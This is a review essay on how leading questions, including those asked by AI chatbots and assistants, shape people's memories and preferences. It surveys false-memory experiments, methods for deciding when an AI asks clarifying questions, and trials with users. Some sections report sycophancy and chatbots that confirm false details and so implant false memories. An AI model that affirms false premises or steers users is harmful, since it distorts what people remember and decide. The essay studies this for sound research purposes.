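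A confirming reply repeats the false detail, appears to provide independent evidence for it, and rewards the person for agreeing. Chan and colleagues cite a 2001 study of witness interviews that found the same effect without AI. People had to make up answers to questions they couldn't answer, and they were more likely to remember those answers as real when the interviewer confirmed them.

They also link their result to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users. But in the tattoo exchange, the chatbot did the opposite and contradicted a user who was right. The experiment measures what happens when an interviewer confirms false details on instruction, not how often an ordinary assistant would do so. Because no human interviewer used the same script, it also can't show that AI is more dangerous than a person who says the same things.

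A week later, the GPT-4 group's false memories had held steady, while those of the group without an interview had nearly doubled. The GPT-4 group no longer had statistically significantly more false memories than the survey group, and it had less than twice as many as the group without an interview, down from more than three times as many. Something other than misleading questions must have raised the false memories of people who had no interview. It may have been the memory test itself, because the test they all took a week earlier included the question of whether they saw the robbers arrive by car, which is closed and neutral but still mentions a car.

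Chan and colleagues also report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high in the GPT-4 group as in the group without an interview (1.02 against 0.475, on a scale up to 3). But any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so the 0.475 average must include zeros from people without false memories. The difference in confidence is therefore partly a result of the difference in the number of false memories. Average confidence in true memories was well above 2 in every group.

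It is also unclear how much of the effect was compliance. After a police chatbot says that the records mention a tattoo, a participant may answer "yes" because they trust the records. Accounting for Wiechert and colleagues' points might have lowered the 36% figure.

### Later work with chatbots and AI-written reports

Several of the same researchers later ran an experiment without an interview. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 180 people read an article and then read an AI summary of it, discuss it with a chatbot, or do neither. Half of the summaries and half of the chatbots mixed false details with true ones. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and remembered the fewest true points.

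Misleading summaries had a weaker effect. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the increase in false memories was not statistically significant, but the researchers' own abstract, reprinted by the MIT Media Lab, counts it as an increase. Conversation again distorted memory more than text did. Hedrih notes that participants took the test right away and that the articles, on topics such as Thai elections, had no personal meaning for them.

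People also absorb errors from AI-written documents about events they already know. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and tested, a day later, how an AI-generated police report affected what they remembered. In a conference abstract on related work, Spearing and colleagues report that errors in such a report can distort memory of the incident. Two safeguards, one of them an active review of the report, gave partial protection. A tenant who reads "the landlord refused to repair the heater" in a draft letter is in a similar position, except that she lived through the events. Checking each sentence against what she remembers should help, but probably not completely.

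*Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) describes an AI interviewer for a research method in which a beep prompts people to notice what is going on in their minds and describe it. Ordinary chat models tend to validate whatever a user says, so the team, working with the psychologist who originated the method, put much of its effort into making the interviewer question people's answers and withhold agreement. The evaluation was qualitative, so there is no error rate to compare with the one Chan and colleagues found, and reports of inner experience cannot be checked against a film.

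For a tenant's assistant, the practical lesson applies to the short remarks between questions. Saying "That's a strong point, since it shows he knew" is friendly but poor interviewing, while "Thanks. What happened next?" does less harm.

### From a stranger's robbery to one's own home

Most of this evidence comes from people who watched a short film about strangers. The systematic review *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* includes a typical study in which 180 people aged 17 to 43 watched three one-minute clips and took a memory test 15 minutes later. A tenant in court describes weeks of her own life, perhaps two months later, and she may lose her home. The film studies could therefore overstate or understate the risk that questions will change her memory or testimony.

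Her memories are richer than those of someone who saw a one-minute clip, so she is unlikely to be persuaded that her heater worked. But research suggests that people can also form false memories about their own lives. In the 1995 "lost in the mall" experiment, Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave participants true stories from their childhood and an invented one about getting lost in a shopping mall. About a quarter came to remember some or all of the invented event, as did 35% in a larger 2023 replication. Chan and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of eight such studies, with 423 participants in total, which classed 30% as having formed a false memory and another 23% as having accepted the invented event to some degree.

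How alarming these figures are depends on what counts as a memory. According to Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*, researchers who reanalyzed data from the 2023 replication found that no participant had formed a fully false memory. Many had described something that really happened to them, or had expressed serious doubts about the invented details. A judge therefore seems unlikely to implant a whole event with one question. A judge's question would usually change something much smaller, such as a date, or whether the complaint came before the notice. The film studies changed small details like these fairly easily, and in the eviction case the order of events could decide the outcome.

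Delay probably makes her more vulnerable, because a faded memory has more gaps to fill. Her stake in the case gives her a reason to think hard before she answers, but also a reason to prefer the version that helps her. Participants who watched a stranger's robbery had no such preference about whether the robbers came by car.

The laboratory figures don't measure the chance that any leading question will plant a false memory, because experimenters choose false premises on purpose. A judge's premises mostly come from the petition, and many of them will be true. A leading question with a true premise still makes the answer weak evidence, but it doesn't plant a false memory. The overall risk in court therefore depends on how often judges' premises are wrong, which these experiments can't measure.

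Asylum interviews may be the closest thing to a hearing without a lawyer. An official questions people about their own past, often long after the events, and the answers can decide where they will live. Sun and colleagues list asylum procedures among the settings where a child's account may be the only evidence. For the same reason, researchers who study real interviews can count the leading questions but usually have no film of the events to check the answers against. Sun and colleagues also point out that interviewers in child abuse investigations rarely learn which of the details they drew out were false, so they have little reason to change how they ask.

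### What people forget without help

Judges who question actively could fairly reply that people also forget things that really happened, and that a questioner who is too afraid of suggestion will leave those facts undiscovered. Dando and Adam's results support them, since the group without an early account recalled only about a third of the details. *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’* summarizes another study that supports them, in which Hyman and colleagues interviewed 51 students three times about real childhood events and invented ones, such as spilling a punch bowl on the bride's parents at a wedding. The researchers gave cues and told the students that they expected full details. Over the three interviews, students' recall of the real events rose from 88.7% to 95.1%, but the share who took up the invented ones also rose, from zero to 25.4%.

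These numbers allow a rough estimate of when such pressure yields more true events than false ones. It added 6.4 percentage points for real events and 25.4 for invented ones. If four out of five events that an interviewer suggests really happened, the interviewer will gain about as many true events as false ones (0.8 × 6.4 and 0.2 × 25.4 are both about 5.1). If fewer of them happened, the interviewer will gain more false events than true ones. The estimate comes from 51 students and treats a recovered fact and a false one as equally important, so the threshold is only illustrative. In an eviction case, one recovered fact can matter more than several wrong details that the landlord's lawyer is there to challenge.

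Hyman's interviewers put the event itself into the question, though, and a judge often doesn't have to. If the tenant has left out the caretaker, only a judge who already knew about him could ask "Did the caretaker promise to pass it on?", and a tenant with a different story might agree anyway. "Did you tell anyone about the heater?" cues her memory but leaves her to supply the person, the place and the promise. The interviewing protocols would save this closed question for late in the conversation, after she has told the rest of the story in her own words.

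## How AI systems choose a clarifying question

Police and child-protection interviewers can follow a protocol that fixes the order of their questions, but an AI assistant that handles all kinds of requests has to decide each time whether to ask a question and which one. The simplest rules are to always ask or never ask. More elaborate systems ask when they generate several answers that disagree, or when the estimated benefit of the user's reply exceeds the effort of giving it. Others learn when to ask from simulated conversations.

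### Never asking and always asking

Most models almost never ask clarifying questions unless someone instructs or trains them to. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, analyzed 5,000 user requests to a commercial assistant. Over half lacked critical information, but models asked for it in fewer than 11% of those cases.

The same researchers built a test, VagueBench, by removing details from complete requests, so they knew exactly what was missing. For example, a request for a five-point summary of an article's economic implications became "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4 asked a clarifying question in response to 10.8% of the vaguest requests, the highest rate among seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro for about 3.6%. The companies have since released newer models, which may ask more often.

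Training probably explains much of this. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of single replies. A rater who sees only the next reply will tend to prefer a complete answer based on a guess to a clarifying question, which helps only after the user answers it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggested this explanation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*.

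The opposite rule, to always ask, is easy to impose with an instruction. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tried requiring a question before every task, because models such as OpenAI's o3 rarely chose to ask, though the questions they did ask were highly accurate. In the VagueBench experiments, Zhang, Bao and colleagues only encouraged the model Qwen3.5-27B to ask. The share of the vaguest requests on which it asked a question rose from about 2% to 47%, but it also asked questions on about 43% of the requests where nothing was missing. The instruction made the model ask more without making it much better at telling when to ask.

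A question asked of everyone, such as a judge's standard question about the condition of the home, can reveal a problem that nobody suspected. A housing service could ask every tenant about court papers, but the same question would frustrate people using a general assistant for unrelated tasks, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

### Asking when answers disagree

If a request is clear, different models should give much the same answer, and if it is vague, they will fill the gaps differently. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, turned this idea into a procedure:

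1. Five different language models answer the request.
2. A program groups the answers by meaning and calculates their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. (Entropy is minus the sum of p × ln p over the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers.) It is 0 if all five agree and about 0.50 if one dissents.
3. If the entropy is 0.45 or more, the request counts as unclear, so one dissenter is enough.
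4. Another model reads the request itself and judges whether something essential is missing. If its verdict conflicts with the entropy, a further model decides.
5. For an unclear request, a model writes three possible questions, each with an imagined reply. The five models answer again in light of each reply, and the question that lowers the entropy most wins.

This can take 25 calls to language models for one request, so Yang and colleagues ran it in advance to produce about 10,000 training examples for a single small model, CLAIM, that asks or answers directly. The verdicts in step 4 conflicted for 52% of the training examples, so neither signal is very reliable on its own.

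On CLAMBER, a set of requests half of which need clarification, CLAIM correctly chose between asking and answering 65% of the time. The untrained model it started from was correct 55% of the time, and ClariLM, an earlier system trained on about 120,000 examples, was correct 64% of the time. On a set of vague task instructions, 88% of which need clarification, CLAIM scored 87%, slightly below what a system would score by always asking.

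A cheaper method is to have one model answer several times, but a single model tends to make the same assumption every time. Comparing one model's repeated answers flagged only 34% of the task instructions as unclear, while comparing answers from the five models flagged 73%. Five models can also share an assumption. If the tenant with the broken heater asks for a letter to her landlord, all five will probably write one. The letters may differ in tone, but those differences won't reveal the court papers in her kitchen drawer.

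Step 5 also has a flaw that matters for neutrality, because it rewards any question whose imagined reply makes the models agree. Suppose the candidate question is "You want the heater fixed, don't you?" and the imagined reply is "Yes". All five models will then write a repair demand, the entropy will fall to zero, and the question will get the best possible score. The score therefore does not distinguish a leading question from one that finds out what the tenant wants.

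### Asking when the reply is worth the trouble

Disagreement also shows nothing about stakes. Models may disagree over whether a letter should be formal or friendly, which hardly matters, and nearly agree on something that could cost the tenant her home. Decision theorists in the 1960s worked out a rule that takes stakes into account, the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to AI assistants. For each question the assistant might ask, it calculates:

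> net value = expected best outcome after the answer − best outcome now − cost of asking

The "best outcome now" is the expected result of the best action the assistant could take without asking. To calculate the first term, the assistant finds the best action after each possible answer and averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. It asks the question with the highest net value, provided that value is above zero. A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action, no matter how uncertain the assistant is.

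The figures in this example are invented. An assistant for tenants has figures showing that 60% of the people who write to it about an eviction have a problem with unpaid rent, 30% with repairs and 10% with retaliation for a complaint. Its advice scores 1 if it addresses the right problem and 0 otherwise. A tenant writes that her landlord wants her out, and the assistant may ask one question before it advises her.

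Without a question, the best guess is unpaid rent, which is right 60% of the time, so the best outcome now is 0.6.

If the assistant asks "Is this about unpaid rent?", the 60% who say yes get the right advice. For the 40% who say no, the best guess is repairs, which is right for 30 of every 40. The expected outcome is 0.9, or 0.85 after subtracting 0.05 for the small effort of typing a one-word answer.

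"What happened?" carries a penalty of 0.2, because she has to write a story and may find it hard. If the story always reveals the problem, everybody gets the right advice, so the outcome is 1.0, or 0.80 after the penalty. The closed question scores higher, at 0.85.

Now suppose that the assistant leaves retaliation off its list of problems. The omission makes it more confident, because it now takes a "no" to mean repairs with certainty. It therefore expects the closed question to lead to perfect advice and values the question at 0.95 after the deduction for asking. The question's actual value is still 0.85, and every tenant who faces retaliation truthfully answers "no" and gets advice about repairs.

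Finally, suppose retaliation is back on the list and wrong advice harms these tenants, perhaps because they lose a defense they could have raised. For them, a mistake is worth −1 instead of 0. The closed question yields 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8, or 0.75 after the 0.05 deduction, so the open question is better, at 0.80.

| Version of the example | No question | "Is this about unpaid rent?" | "What happened?" |
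|---|---|---|---|
| All three problems on the list | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Retaliation missing, as the assistant sees it | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Retaliation missing, as it turns out for tenants | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80, if the assistant recognizes retaliation in the story |
| All three on the list, and mistakes about retaliation cost 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The higher stakes change the assistant's choice only because its list of possible problems includes retaliation again. If the assistant gave retaliation zero probability, it would multiply the harm by zero and still prefer the closed question, however severe the harm. A system can choose only questions about problems it has considered, much as the judges in the protective-order hearings took their questions from the petition.

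The formula is therefore biased against open questions. Their main advantage is that they can bring out something nobody expected, and a calculation based on a list of expected problems does not count this advantage. A language model might well recognize retaliation from the tenant's story even though retaliation was not on its list, but it would have to ask for the story first.

However, the example allows only one question, and a second would help the closed approach a lot. If the assistant could follow a "no" with "Is it about repairs?", it would sort all three groups correctly and score 0.93, after an average deduction of 0.07 for asking questions. That beats the open question even when mistakes about retaliation are penalized heavily. When the list of problems is short and complete, quick closed questions are more efficient. But a second question would not help an assistant that never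 considered retaliation, because after one "no" it would be certain the problem was repairs and would not ask another.

The open question's value also depends on the generous assumption that every story reveals the problem. If one story in ten does not, and the assistant falls back on its guess of unpaid rent, the value in the last version drops from 0.80 to 0.75, a tie.

The example also favors the closed question by assuming that each tenant has exactly one problem. The tenant with the broken heater does owe rent, so she would answer "yes", and the assistant would conclude with certainty that her problem was unpaid rent, which is only the landlord's side of it.

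### Agents that weigh their questions

Dong and colleagues' agent asks only closed questions, not open ones such as "What happened?", because the calculation needs a finite set of possible answers. They tested it on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping, using the models GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one game, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1, and in another it had to find which of 15 diseases a patient had for a reward of 10. The penalty per question was the same in both games, but the agent kept asking questions for longer in the disease game.

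The researchers compared the value-of-information agent with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, or asked until their confidence passed a threshold. It matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned only the other agents for each condition. In the guessing games with Gemini, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best of the other agents.

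The agent did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. At a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. An agent that valued its questions correctly would also have asked nothing, so this one must have overestimated the value of the answers. This may be partly because the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. The formula depends on those probabilities, and they may also be less accurate for a tenant's legal problem, since identifying one is probably more like diagnosing a disease than identifying an animal.

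Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an agent called REVOIR that can also ask open-ended questions. In their test on ambiguous factual questions, it works like this at each turn:

1. A language model proposes five guesses about what the user means and scores how well each one fits the conversation so far.
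2. It writes five possible questions and imagines how the user would reply to each of them under each guess.
3. For each imagined reply, it updates the guesses, drafts an answer and scores how well the answer would serve the user.
4. It subtracts the cost, which rises when the user has to read or write more words than a set budget allows.
5. It asks the best question if that beats answering now, and otherwise answers.

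REVOIR doesn't need a list from its designers, but it can weigh only the five guesses the language model generated. If all five concern unpaid rent and repairs, no question will get credit for uncovering retaliation.

REVOIR improved correctness only modestly on the factual questions. Using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, it scored 0.54 out of 1 when it asked roughly two questions, compared with 0.49 for answering immediately. With five or six questions, it scored 0.55. A system that had seen the correct answer and only rephrased it scored 0.62. A variant of REVOIR that asked questions to reduce uncertainty, regardless of their effect on the answer, did not score above 0.54 even with as many as nine questions.

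The household test showed larger differences. An agent had to cook while respecting preferences it didn't know, such as wanting non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of them, compared with 44% for a model that earlier researchers had trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many. It also satisfied about six points more than an agent that always asked. Without examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied only about half, roughly the same as always asking but with one-eleventh of the questions. Those examples evidently gave it better guesses to choose among.

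An assistant can sometimes avoid both asking and guessing by answering every likely meaning of a question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, and it listed the actors from several versions of the film. Such answers scored higher than every method that involved asking a clarifying question, partly because the scoring didn't penalize length. A tenant who couldn't name her problem can recognize it in a reply with a short paragraph each on unpaid rent, repairs and retaliation. But such a reply takes longer to read, and it may still omit her problem.

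### Learning when to ask

Other researchers have the model learn from examples which questions pay off. In an early version of the task, from 2019, systems mostly picked or ranked clarifying questions one at a time, and researchers checked whether each question looked relevant. Zhang, Knox and Choi instead judged a question by what happened afterward. Their training method begins with a factual question that has several correct answers, depending on what the person means. (A question about "football" may concern either of two sports.)

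1. The method creates one simulated user for each correct answer.
2. The model drafts several replies, some of them direct answers and others clarifying questions.
3. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question, and the model then gives that user a final answer.
4. The method ranks the drafts by how many simulated users ended up with the answer they wanted. If a direct answer ties with a question, the direct answer wins, so that the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly.
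5. The model trains on these rankings.

This method improved a combined measure of correct and complete answers by 4–5% over training on single replies, and a version that could also answer directly was 3% better at judging when to ask. The gains are small, but no one has to write rules about when a question is appropriate. According to *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), later training methods have rewarded questions for the information they bring out at each turn, or for their effect over several turns.

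Zhang, Bao and colleagues combine these two rewards. They let a stronger model, which has access to the missing details, propose questions at each point in a simulated conversation. They credit each question for the details it brings out immediately and for the quality of the final answers it later makes possible. After this training, Qwen3.5-27B asked clarifying questions about 88–91% of vague requests and only 5% of complete ones. On the vaguest requests, the score for how well its final answer covered the user's needs rose from 0.38 to 0.67. Without the credit for later turns, the score reached only 0.60.

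These results show that a model can learn when to ask, and asking too rarely is probably easy to fix. But in this training, a good question is narrowly defined as one that recovers a detail the researchers had removed from the original request.

### Scoring the whole conversation

A model can reach the right answer by asking the user too many questions, and most tests don't show this. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores whole conversations. Its test, RegretBench, uses about 6,300 ambiguous factual questions and 377 product searches. Each comes with a list of possible meanings and the features that distinguish them, such as the year of a film or the country of a political party. A simulated user has one of these meanings in mind, and the model may ask up to five questions in its own words.

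The model earns 1 point for identifying the right meaning. It loses points for every word it produces, for questions that don't target a listed feature, for continuing to ask when the meaning is already clear, and for replies in which the user is unsure. Its regret is the difference between its score and that of a reference strategy that knows the possible meanings and features, but not which meaning the user intends.

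| Model | Right meaning | Average turns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.66 |
| GPT 4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.44 |
| K2-V2 | 39% | 0.0 | 0.27 |
| K2Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | −4.24 |

K2-V2 almost never asked a question, and it got the meaning right less than half as often as the best model. K2Think V2 asked constantly and used so many words that its score fell far below zero. GPT 4.1, a much older model, almost tied for first place by asking roughly one question and then answering. But even Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved less than half of the reference strategy's improvement over answering immediately.

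The results were worse for product searches. Of the three models tested, the best did about as well as answering without asking a question, and the other two did worse. Product requests depend on preferences about budget, features and intended use, so they are more like the tenant's choice between staying and leaving than a question about a film. On this evidence, models that are good at clarifying facts may be poor at clarifying what people want.

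Ta and colleagues also made the simulated users vague or contradictory. Qwen 3.5 Flash then asked about twice as many questions, and its score fell from 0.57 to 0.43 and 0.40 in the two conditions. Llama 4 Maverick still found the right meaning about 77% of the time, but it needed more turns.

RegretBench includes only questions whose ambiguity a reader can see, which limits what it can show about a novice's request. It includes "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?" because forts often share names, but leaves out questions whose ambiguity shows up only in background documents, since an assistant would have no reason to ask a clarifying question. That is fair to the models, but it excludes cases like the tenant's request for a letter, where the danger comes from something the request doesn't suggest.

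Second, the penalty for unlisted questions discourages open ones. "What happened?" names no feature, so the scoring program would probably mark it as unsupported. The prompt that improved scores most includes an instruction not to ask "Which person do you mean?" if the model can ask about something more concrete, such as a profession. That is sensible for identifying one of several people with the same name. But a model trained on this score, as the researchers suggest future models might be, would learn to start with narrow questions, whereas bench guides advise starting with open ones.

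### Acting first and checking afterward

People don't usually resolve ambiguity by asking in advance. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examines 100 conversations in which one person told another how to build a structure in Minecraft. It compares the builders' questions with those that language models asked at the same points.

The builders asked 182 clarifying questions, mostly about the task, such as which color or direction to use. They almost never asked what an ambiguous expression like "the previous one" referred to. Instead, they guessed, placed a block and often asked "like that?". In 16 cases where an expression could refer to more than one place or object, the builders never asked directly, while Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question in five of them. The models asked fewer questions about the task than the builders did and never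 used "like that?".

The comparison slightly overstates how readily the models ask questions, because the models playing builders had instructions to include a question if anything might be unclear. One person judged which questions were relevant, and the models were small or old by current standards.

Guessing first works in Minecraft because a misplaced block is easy to move and the other person is watching. REVOIR's calculations led to a similar result. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, it asked roughly one question per conversation instead of two and relied on corrections for the rest, and its answers became slightly more accurate. A tenant can also correct a draft letter, but she would notice a wrong date more easily than a missing defense.

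It is unclear whether more reasoning makes models ask more questions. Madge and colleagues found that Llama 2 asked more questions when prompted to think step by step. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini asked very few questions above low reasoning effort, and it seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check whether it had understood the request.

### Users who know what they meant

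Nearly all of these results come from simulated users, which are language models that play the person asking for help. Researchers use them because the tests are cheap and repeatable, and because they can check whether the assistant found out what the user meant. For this check, researchers have to decide what the user means before the conversation starts.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tell their simulated user, "You know what you meant". It must answer in one sentence, using only the background information that the researchers supply, and dismiss any question that this information can't answer. Zhang, Bao and colleagues' simulated user likewise has the complete request and reveals a missing detail only when a question matches it. According to *Not Every User Says It All*, the standard tests for AI agents also use a simulated user that has the full task.

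A simulated user who answers from background notes can't show whether a question steers people. If the assistant asks "When did the landlord refuse to fix the heater?", the simulated tenant can find no refusal in her notes and call the question irrelevant. A real tenant has no notes to check, and the memory experiments suggest that she might accept that the landlord refused and later remember it happening. A language model playing the tenant might also accept the false premise, since such models tend to agree, but that would measure the model's suggestibility, not the real tenant's.

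The same problem is worse for preferences. If a real tenant is undecided, "Do you want to fight the eviction or negotiate more time?" could steer her away from leaving with her deposit. A simulated tenant's instructions would already include "wants to stay" or "wants to leave". Zhang, Bao and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may emerge or change during a conversation, which their fixed set of details can't capture.

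Simulating vague, contradictory or inattentive users doesn't solve this, because it makes their replies noisier without changing what they want. In one of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, the simulated user sometimes said things like "Just go with your best guess." A real person who says this may have no preference, but for the simulated user there was still a correct answer.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that, leaving aside the burden of asking, a question can't lower the best outcome an assistant can expect, because the assistant could always ignore the reply. Their proof, too, assumes that a question changes only what the assistant knows. If a question also changes what the tenant remembers or wants, it can cause harm that the formula leaves out.

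Simulated users can reveal one kind of steering, which comes from leaving out a possibility when the right answer is a fact. A researcher could simulate tenants who face retaliation, remove retaliation from the assistant's list of possibilities, and count how many tenants get advice about repairs. REVOIR's tests already do something similar, because the agent must generate its own guesses and loses points if the user's real meaning isn't among them. RegretBench would detect the same mistake, but only for meanings on its own list.

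Checking the simulated users against people helps less than it might seem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read finished conversations and judge whether the assistant's last answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts agreed with the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. But the researchers had told each reader what the question was supposed to mean, so the readers, like the simulated user, knew the intended meaning from the start.

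In ten of the disagreements, people accepted an answer that the simulated user had rejected, and about six of these answers conflicted with the meaning the readers had just been given. The researchers describe the people as more lenient. If readers can accept a plausible answer to a slightly different question within minutes of learning what they were supposed to want, a tenant who is unsure what she wants might do so more easily. So few cases prove little, but they suggest that simulated users are harder to steer than real ones.

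Researchers could program a simulated user to be suggestible, but they would have to decide in advance how suggestible, and the results would mostly reflect that decision. To measure how much a question shapes what people want, they need to ask similar people different questions and compare their choices. Those choices also depend on the options offered. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a trial with real participants, each clarifying question offers two preferences, so the trial can't show what people would have said if neither suited them.

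## Trials of how clarifying questions affect the people who answer them

Trials with people can show how a question affects the person answering it, which simulated users can't. In these trials, people generally like well-chosen questions and feel that the assistant's answers suit them better, but they check those answers less. There is little evidence on whether the questions change what people want.

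### A smart lock and two questions

In *Is That Clear?*, Chengbo Zheng and colleagues gave 180 adults three everyday decisions each from a set of six: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, planning a trip to New York, renting an apartment, buying a car and arranging a dinner for friends. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a matter of taste. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to do it themselves.

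Half of the participants got the assistant's answer right away. The other half first answered two questions covering two of the three parts. Each question offered two options and named a drawback of each. For installation, participants could choose "Put it on yourself", at the risk of a door that sticks, or "Have someone fit it", for an extra charge.

Each participant saw one answer that met all the requirements and two that each had one planted fault. In one faulty answer about the lock, the assistant went along with the participant's wish to install it herself, but the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could catch the fault by checking the answer against them. They then marked the paragraphs they wanted changed or accepted the answer as it was.

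| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time deciding what to change | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| All answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Fault in a part the assistant had asked about | – | 60% |
| Fault in the part it had not asked about | – | 43% |

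The questions made people more likely to accept both correct and faulty answers. Part of this increase is a benefit, because the assistant knew their tastes. Participants asked for a different option to suit their preferences on 11% of the answers, down from 19%. On average, people still distinguished correct answers from faulty ones about as well, with a gap between the two acceptance rates of 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them.

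The average combines different results for different parts, though. When the fault was in the part the assistant had not asked about, people accepted the answer 43% of the time, not much more than the 39% among people who were asked no questions. When the fault was in a part it had asked about, they accepted the answer 60% of the time. The assistant had picked an option at random for the part it had not asked about, which gave participants another reason to object. But their written requests show the same pattern. They named the planted fault in 37% of the answers where it lay outside the questions and in 23% of those where it lay inside them.

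These effects are modest. If questions made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap in the acceptance of faulty answers at least as large as the observed one about three times in a hundred. On stricter measures, the two groups did not differ reliably. The group without questions named the fault in 38% of faulty answers, compared with 30% for the group with questions. Asked afterward, the group without questions said they had noticed the fault in 50% of faulty answers, compared with 40% for the group with questions.

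Participants usually kept the faulty paragraph unless they had clearly noticed the problem. Those who later said they had spotted it kept the paragraph 24% of the time. Those who had only suspected that something was wrong kept it 90% of the time, about as often as those who had noticed nothing.

### Being asked feels like being understood

Zheng and colleagues explain the result with grounding, the process by which people talking assure each other that they have understood well enough to go on. When an assistant asks a question and its reply reflects the answer, the person feels that the matter is settled. But the assistant has only shown that it took in a preference, and it may still have missed the deadline that goes with it.

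The participants' ratings fit this account. On seven-point scales, those who had answered questions rated the assistant higher than the other group did for understanding what mattered to them (5.4 against 4.9), and they felt less need to double-check its plans (5.1 against 5.7). General trust in the assistant did not differ reliably between the groups, so the added confidence apparently applied only to this task.

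Personalization could explain much of the same pattern. Paragraphs that followed a participant's own choice may have looked right to that participant. Kramer (2007), in *The Effect of Measurement Task Transparency on Preference Construction*, suggested that people's response to a personalized offer may depend on how easily they recognize their own stated preferences in it. The trial can't separate the two explanations because every question also shaped the assistant's answer. Adding a group whose replies the assistant ignored could separate them. Familiarity may also account for some of the faster reading, since these participants had already thought about two of the three parts.

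The trial used unusually good questions. The researchers picked 18 from 54 candidates, kept them balanced, and got usefulness ratings of about 8 out of 10. They wrote the roughly 200-word answers in advance. None of the decisions was a legal problem or had real consequences, and a tenant who may lose her home will probably read a letter more carefully than these participants read about earbuds.

However, she may also face mistakes that are harder to catch. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed a violated requirement, but only one noticed a factual error that contradicted the assistant's sources, so the main trial left out factual errors. An assistant's letter about a broken heater could contain either kind of mistake. She could see if it gave the wrong date for her talk with the caretaker, but she would have no on-screen list of what the law requires.

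Suppose the assistant asks the tenant whether she wants the heater repaired or replaced, then writes a paragraph that follows her choice and states that the landlord "refused" to act. On this evidence, she is less likely to question that paragraph than any other. Zheng and colleagues propose that assistants double-check the parts of an answer they asked about and prompt users to compare the answer with their requirements. For the tenant, "What did the caretaker say when you told him?" would be a better prompt than "Does this look right?" because it makes her recall the event before she approves the sentence.

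### What people gain from questions

People often don't know which details an expert would need. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which language models did well on medical scenarios when given the full description. When laypeople acted out the same scenarios with the same models, performance fell by more than half, to the level of people without a model.

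The Google team therefore trained and prompted an assistant to ask for context. In their trial, 130 people discussed a health question of their own with this assistant and with the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. The new assistant asked a question in 96% of its first replies, while the ordinary one did so in about 10%. People then described their situation in more detail. When asked whether a rash had any symptoms, one person replied, "I have painful itching".

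Participants rated the questioning assistant as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. But when they compared the two assistants directly, they had no clear preference on efficiency or on which they would use next time. The questioning assistant also showed its answer so far in a separate column, so the layout may explain some of the higher ratings. Nobody checked whether its medical information was any better, and the smart-lock trial suggests that feeling understood is not a reliable sign that it was.

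The layout mattered because people overlook questions. In an earlier round of interviews, the assistant scattered its questions through long replies, and only one of ten participants answered any of them directly. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". When a prototype asked questions for several turns before giving any answer, eight of ten preferred it to one that answered immediately. So a tenant may well overlook a question about court papers in the last line of a two-page reply.

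Questions can also work better than asking people to describe what they want. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), 388 people taught GPT-4 their preferences on one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a program should accept. Some wrote a paragraph, while others spent five minutes answering GPT-4's questions, which were open-ended, yes-or-no, or about concrete examples. GPT-4 then estimated how each person would judge new cases.

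In six or seven of ten comparisons, depending on the measure, the model's estimates were better after people answered questions than after they wrote a paragraph. Yes-or-no questions led to better estimates than the paragraph on all three subjects, although the sample was too small to rule out chance on the one about bread. People found most kinds of questioning no more tiring than writing.

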